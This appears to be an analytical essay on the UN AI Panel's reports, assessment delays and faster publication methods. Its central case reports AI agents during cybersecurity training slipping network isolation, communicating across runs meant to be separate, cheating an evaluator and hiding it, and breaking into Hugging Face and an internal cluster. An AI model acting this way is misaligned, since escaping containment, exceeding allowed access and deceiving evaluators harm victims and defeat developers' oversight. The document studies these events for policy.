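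*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays the findings and the co-chairs' warnings without criticism. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, is more favourable. It praises the report for placing the global South at the centre and for recognising Chinese open-weight models, though it also notes the short preparation time and the Panel's dependence on rich donors. Neither article states government policy. They suggest that the report is acceptable in China, but they are not evidence that Beijing would let outside evaluators examine Chinese models.

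Stubb hopes to draw in both the United States and China. He told Politico that he would prefer an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN's name. The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington later that week, and Axios reported that their governments agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI. If the most important talks take place there, the Panel's findings will matter only as far as officials from the two countries choose to raise them.

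## Keeping the assessment current

By the time officials take the UN Panel's findings into their next negotiation, developers may already have replaced the AI systems those findings describe. The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Within two weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and part of what the Panel had written about losing control of AI agents was out of date.

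### The evidence dilemma and its three delays

Both AI bodies warn of an evidence dilemma, but with different emphases. Bengio and colleagues worry about acting too early as well as too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the danger of waiting. In the executive summary, its members write that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. Someone who read only the panel's summary might conclude that acting sooner is always safer, but a hasty rule can also do damage.

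Part of the dilemma has no remedy, because nobody can study a harm before it happens. But some evidence exists for months before it reaches a government, and that time consists of three delays:

- The *research delay* runs from an event to the first study or disclosure that assessors can use.
- The *publication delay* runs from the evidence cut-off, the date after which the writers consider no new research, to the day the assessment appears.
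- The *update delay* runs from publication to the next edition.

The research delay can be the longest. The Panel's July report states that around a third of teachers use AI, but the figure dates from 2024. Hong and colleagues ran their biology trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026, when more capable models were already on sale.

The delay between evidence and publication varied across the Panel's findings. The July report cites a news article from 1 June, a month before publication. Its chart of benchmark scores ends earlier, in April or May, depending on which of the chart's two headings is right. Epoch AI's correction of the FrontierMath benchmark came out in June, too late for the chart. Assessors should therefore date each important figure as well as the whole report.

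The Panel's update delay will be about ten months if the next report is ready for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

### How far capabilities move in the meantime

According to the Panel, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of what these delays mean. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If the evidence cut-off is three months before publication, task length will have grown by a factor of about 1.3 (2^(3/7)) at the slower rate and about 1.7 (2^(3/4)) at the faster one by publication.

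| Time of reading | Months since the cut-off | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months later | 9 | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| Ten months later | 13 | 3.6 times | 9.5 times |
| A year later | 15 | 4.4 times | 13.5 times |

Suppose agents could complete four-hour tasks at the cut-off. By publication day they could complete tasks of five to seven hours, and a year later tasks of about 18 to 54 hours. A hospital that still planned its defences around the four-hour figure would badly underestimate the agents.

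The table also shows that assessors would gain more by publishing every six months than by cutting the publication delay from three months to one. With the shorter delay, readers a year after publication would face growth of 3.6 to 9.5 times instead of 4.4 to 13.5. With an edition every six months and the same three-month delay, the growth before the next edition would be only 2.4 to 4.8 times.

All of this assumes the trend continues, and it has already changed once. In data the Panel reproduces, the doubling time was 6.6 months at first and 4.6 months from October 2024. Over 15 months, the older rate would give 4.8-fold growth and the newer rate 9.6-fold. Progress could also slow, and assessors might not notice for a while because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

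Task length also does not measure risk. An agent that can work on tasks four times as long is not four times as dangerous, and the danger can jump when capabilities hardly change, for example when a developer publishes a model's weights. Even as a measure of capability, task length makes progress look unusually dramatic. An Epoch AI index of about 40 benchmarks, which the Panel prints beside it, has been rising by 15.3 points a year. About 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, so a year-old assessment would be roughly two such steps behind. A minister can probably picture that more easily than a factor of 13.

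The Panel treats one set of ageing results as a floor for current capabilities. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel notes that capabilities have improved since then. Treating old results as a floor is useful for capabilities, but it doesn't work for defences, because if a safeguard stopped 95% of attacks last year, it may stop far fewer now.

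### Ways to publish sooner

The United Nations describes the Panel as a body "designed to move with the technology". An annual report alone cannot keep up with the technology, but assessors can supplement it in several ways.

| Method | What it speeds up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Nothing, but it covers every subject together | Parts of it are soon out of date |
| Key Update | New findings on a few subjects between editions | Readers may see the new risks without the new defences |
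| Thematic brief | An answer to one urgent question | Less time for review, and a disputable choice of subject |
| Continuously updated review | Both publication and updates | Permanent staff costs, and several versions in circulation |
| Trigger indicator | The decision to reassess | Someone has to watch it, and the threshold may be wrong |

The International AI Safety Report published two Key Updates between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Splitting the subjects allowed the capabilities update to come out without waiting for the work on safeguards. But anyone who read only the October update would have learned about new dangers without learning about progress against them.

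Medical researchers go further with living reviews. They repeat the same search at short intervals and revise the conclusion whenever a new study changes it. The World Health Organization used this method for its guidance on COVID-19 drugs. It worked well because many trials addressed much the same question, such as whether a drug reduced deaths. Some questions about AI are similar. Epoch AI and AISI published several estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models in 2026 alone, and a single page that tracked them would be more useful than an annual paragraph. A living review would suit loss of control less well, because the next piece of evidence may be quite unlike the last.

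A trigger indicator is a threshold, chosen in advance, that obliges assessors to review a finding when it is reached. UN bodies use something similar for food insecurity, where a set level can prompt intervention. For a finding about hospitals, the trigger could be the first open-weight model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network. Choosing the trigger in advance would keep assessors from deciding what to review based on headlines. The threshold must be observable, which rules out task lengths beyond the range of METR's current tests.

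Incidents can also serve as triggers if someone records them quickly. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. It contains an AI-generated summary and a warning that the monitor does not represent the OECD's official views. An entry like this is enough to justify starting an inquiry but too weak to support a finding.

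None of these methods shortens the research delay. Even assessors who publish every week may not know about an incident that a company has not disclosed.

### From breach to brief in ten weeks

The agents' activity at OpenAI had begun before the UN Panel's July report came out. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page introducing its first thematic brief, the activity took place between May and July 2026, during cybersecurity training and evaluations. Without a human directing the individual steps, agents got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

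On 1 July, the Panel cited laboratory cases of AI systems that violated safety instructions while a more serious case was under way at a leading developer. Writing faster would not have helped, because the public did not learn of the breach until mid-July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, ends | 0 |
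| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried it out | 7 |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report but gives no date | 11 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research, publish their reports | 44 |
| 21 September | The UN Panel releases its brief | 70 |

The July dates up to the 20th come from OpenAI's technical report. The promise of 24 July comes from the business magazine Fortune (2026), which also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before because the company was still investigating.

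The main reports took 44 days to appear, and the Panel then needed at most 26 more to respond. A body that wants to respond faster to such events would therefore gain more if developers had to disclose them promptly than if it wrote faster.

The Panel based its account of the incident on disclosures by both companies and METR's investigation, alongside wider research. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had enlisted METR and Redwood Research to assess one part of the incident independently. Almost everything known about the breach therefore came from the companies involved or from evaluators one of them had invited. Hugging Face's disclosures are a partial check, because a victim has little reason to protect the company behind the attack.

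The Panel separated what happened from what might happen. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and their activity extended to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The American news site Common Dreams quotes the Panel's list of failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Investigators can check these findings about a past event against logs.

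The Panel examined how the same mechanisms could become more dangerous in more capable future agents. Its members gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but they did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, press release, 2026).

Drawing conclusions about the future from the incident depends on an argument about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. An ordinary system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, and making it more competent usually helps. More competence can make matters worse with a misaligned agent, because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal and at hiding what it does. The Panel considers the breach a documented example of misalignment.

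One example can show that a mechanism exists, but to estimate how common it is, researchers would also need to know how many comparable runs stayed within their limits. Bengio argued that the case was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, which is a reason to collect those figures but does not replace them.

The Panel treated the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Its more serious concern was that today's training methods may produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, break safety rules they have understood and hide what they did. The Panel also pointed out that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This may be the most useful conclusion for preparedness, because it holds even if the concern about training is exaggerated. A hospital in a country without AI developers can learn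 from such incidents only if somebody collects and shares the reports.

### What the brief gained and lost by its timing

Waiting for the August reports improved the brief. In July, the OECD's summary described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR later judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers. METR also established how many agents had exchanged messages. Without that count, readers of a late July brief might have taken the breach for the work of a few agents.

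But the Panel published the brief before it had finished editing it. It promised to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, which is a good rule because officials who quote the brief can name the version they used. The press release also seems rushed, since it prints one sentence by a Panel member twice. That mistake is harmless, but an error in a finding might circulate for weeks before anyone corrected it.

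The brief is also narrow, concentrating on one incident at one company and one possible route to losing control. The Panel could write it because OpenAI, under considerable pressure, had published a detailed account of the incident. If assessors pick the best-documented incidents, they will focus on the companies that disclose the most.

The choice of subject was also controversial. In July, the Panel had listed the environment, child safety, governance instruments and sectors such as financial markets as possible subjects for briefs. The list was open-ended but did not include AI agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the Panel took up this incident first and why it treated the breach as a problem of AI agents. They see the breach as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that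 happened to involve an agent.

The incident was new and serious enough to justify a reassessment, because agents broke into another company's systems without being instructed to. The Panel's decision would have been easier to defend if it had published that criterion beforehand. The complaint about corporate conduct is only partly fair, since the Panel's first lesson was that people had neglected basic security.

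Tucker and colleagues are more convincing about language. They quote the Panel's statement that some agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of the group. Elsewhere, the Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but "willingly" goes beyond such shorthand. Tucker and colleagues argue that agents only produce text that is plausible given their training data and the input, and that readers should not infer intentions from it.

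This weakens claims about why the agents gained access to systems they should not have reached, but it does not affect the finding that they gained access, which rests on their actions. An assessor could express high confidence in the sequence of actions and much lower confidence in any motive. The Panel had nearly four weeks after the main reports to make that distinction sentence by sentence, and a slower review would probably have caught the places where the Panel had not done so.

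### Precaution as finding or choice

The Panel refused to treat uncertainty as reassuring, a position close to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a well-known version of that principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

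Some of what this principle requires is scientific. Experts can judge whether a harm would be reversible, how long it takes to prepare for it, and whether the evidence rules it out. For example, it is a scientific finding that nobody has shown future agents to be controllable, and this is true whether or not any government acts on it.

What to do about it is a policy choice. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and would prevent a loss of €1 billion. On average, it pays for itself if the annual probability of the loss is above 1%. If scientists can say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 5%, the calculation does not show whether the safeguard is worth buying. A cautious government will buy it, while another that accepts the same science may prefer to spend the money on nurses. Precaution can also be a reason against delay, because people may die if a useful medical system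 is held back.

Tucker and colleagues think the argument about catastrophe is unnecessary because liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action and doesn't depend on contested scenarios. Their argument works fairly well for the Hugging Face breach, which had an identifiable company and victim, but less well for the largest risks. In a passage they quote, the Panel observed that it may be hard to prove what caused a loss or what reasonable care would have been, and that some losses are too large for one company to cover.

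As a scientific body, the Panel has a mandate that doesn't allow it to recommend either liability or a technical fix. It kept to this rule by describing practices from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. It came closer to making a recommendation when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. At the UN, "collective security" implies a role for states acting together, and that is for governments to decide.

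### Using AI to speed up the synthesis

Assessors could shorten some delays by letting AI do part of the reading. According to the UN Panel's July report, AI assistance may have cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings. But screening is only one stage of an assessment. If it took three weeks out of twelve, a 60% saving would shorten the assessment by nine working days, to just over ten weeks. People would still need as long as before to weigh the studies, argue about them and revise the text.

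AI may save more time on raw evidence. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI incident at one minute each would take one person almost 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks. Investigators of the next such incident will need either a large team or software that picks out what they should read.

Assessors can test how much such software misses. Suppose an AI model screens 10,000 papers and discards 9,000. Researchers read a random sample of 300 discarded papers and find that three, or 1%, were relevant, so the model has probably discarded around 90 relevant papers in total. The assessors can then decide whether this is acceptable for their question, and they should publish the figure. They should also sample each language separately. Most AI models work much better in English than in most other languages, so a model might discard a larger share of the relevant studies from countries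 that the literature already neglects.

A more awkward problem is that the best models come from the companies under assessment. A model could summarise criticism of its own developer too mildly, even if nobody intended the bias. Assessors could give the same papers to models from two competing developers and read the originals wherever the summaries differ. When they use AI for drafting, they should remember the Panel's warning that it produces fluent text more easily than factual text, since a wrong number is harder to catch in a smooth paragraph than in a clumsy one.

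Even a flawless synthesis by AI would lack some of the authority an assessment has when experts from different fields and countries have argued about the evidence and are prepared to defend the result. When a minister objects to a finding, a member of the Panel can explain which counter-arguments the experts considered and why they rejected them. The experts also learn from the argument and take that knowledge home, where governments may ask their advice.

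Deliberation takes time, and groups of scientists have their own biases, including the caution that led climate researchers to underestimate some effects. A government in the middle of a cyberattack may prefer an adequate answer tomorrow to an authoritative one in ten weeks. AI-assisted monitoring with a quick check by a few experts would probably serve it better, as long as nobody presents the result as the judgement of the whole Panel.

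For an annual report, assessors could leave most of the searching, sorting and reference checking to AI, and decide themselves how much weight a study deserves and how certain a finding is. They should use the time they save for discussion. The UN Panel's members met in person for only three days before their first report, and nine more working days would quadruple that time.
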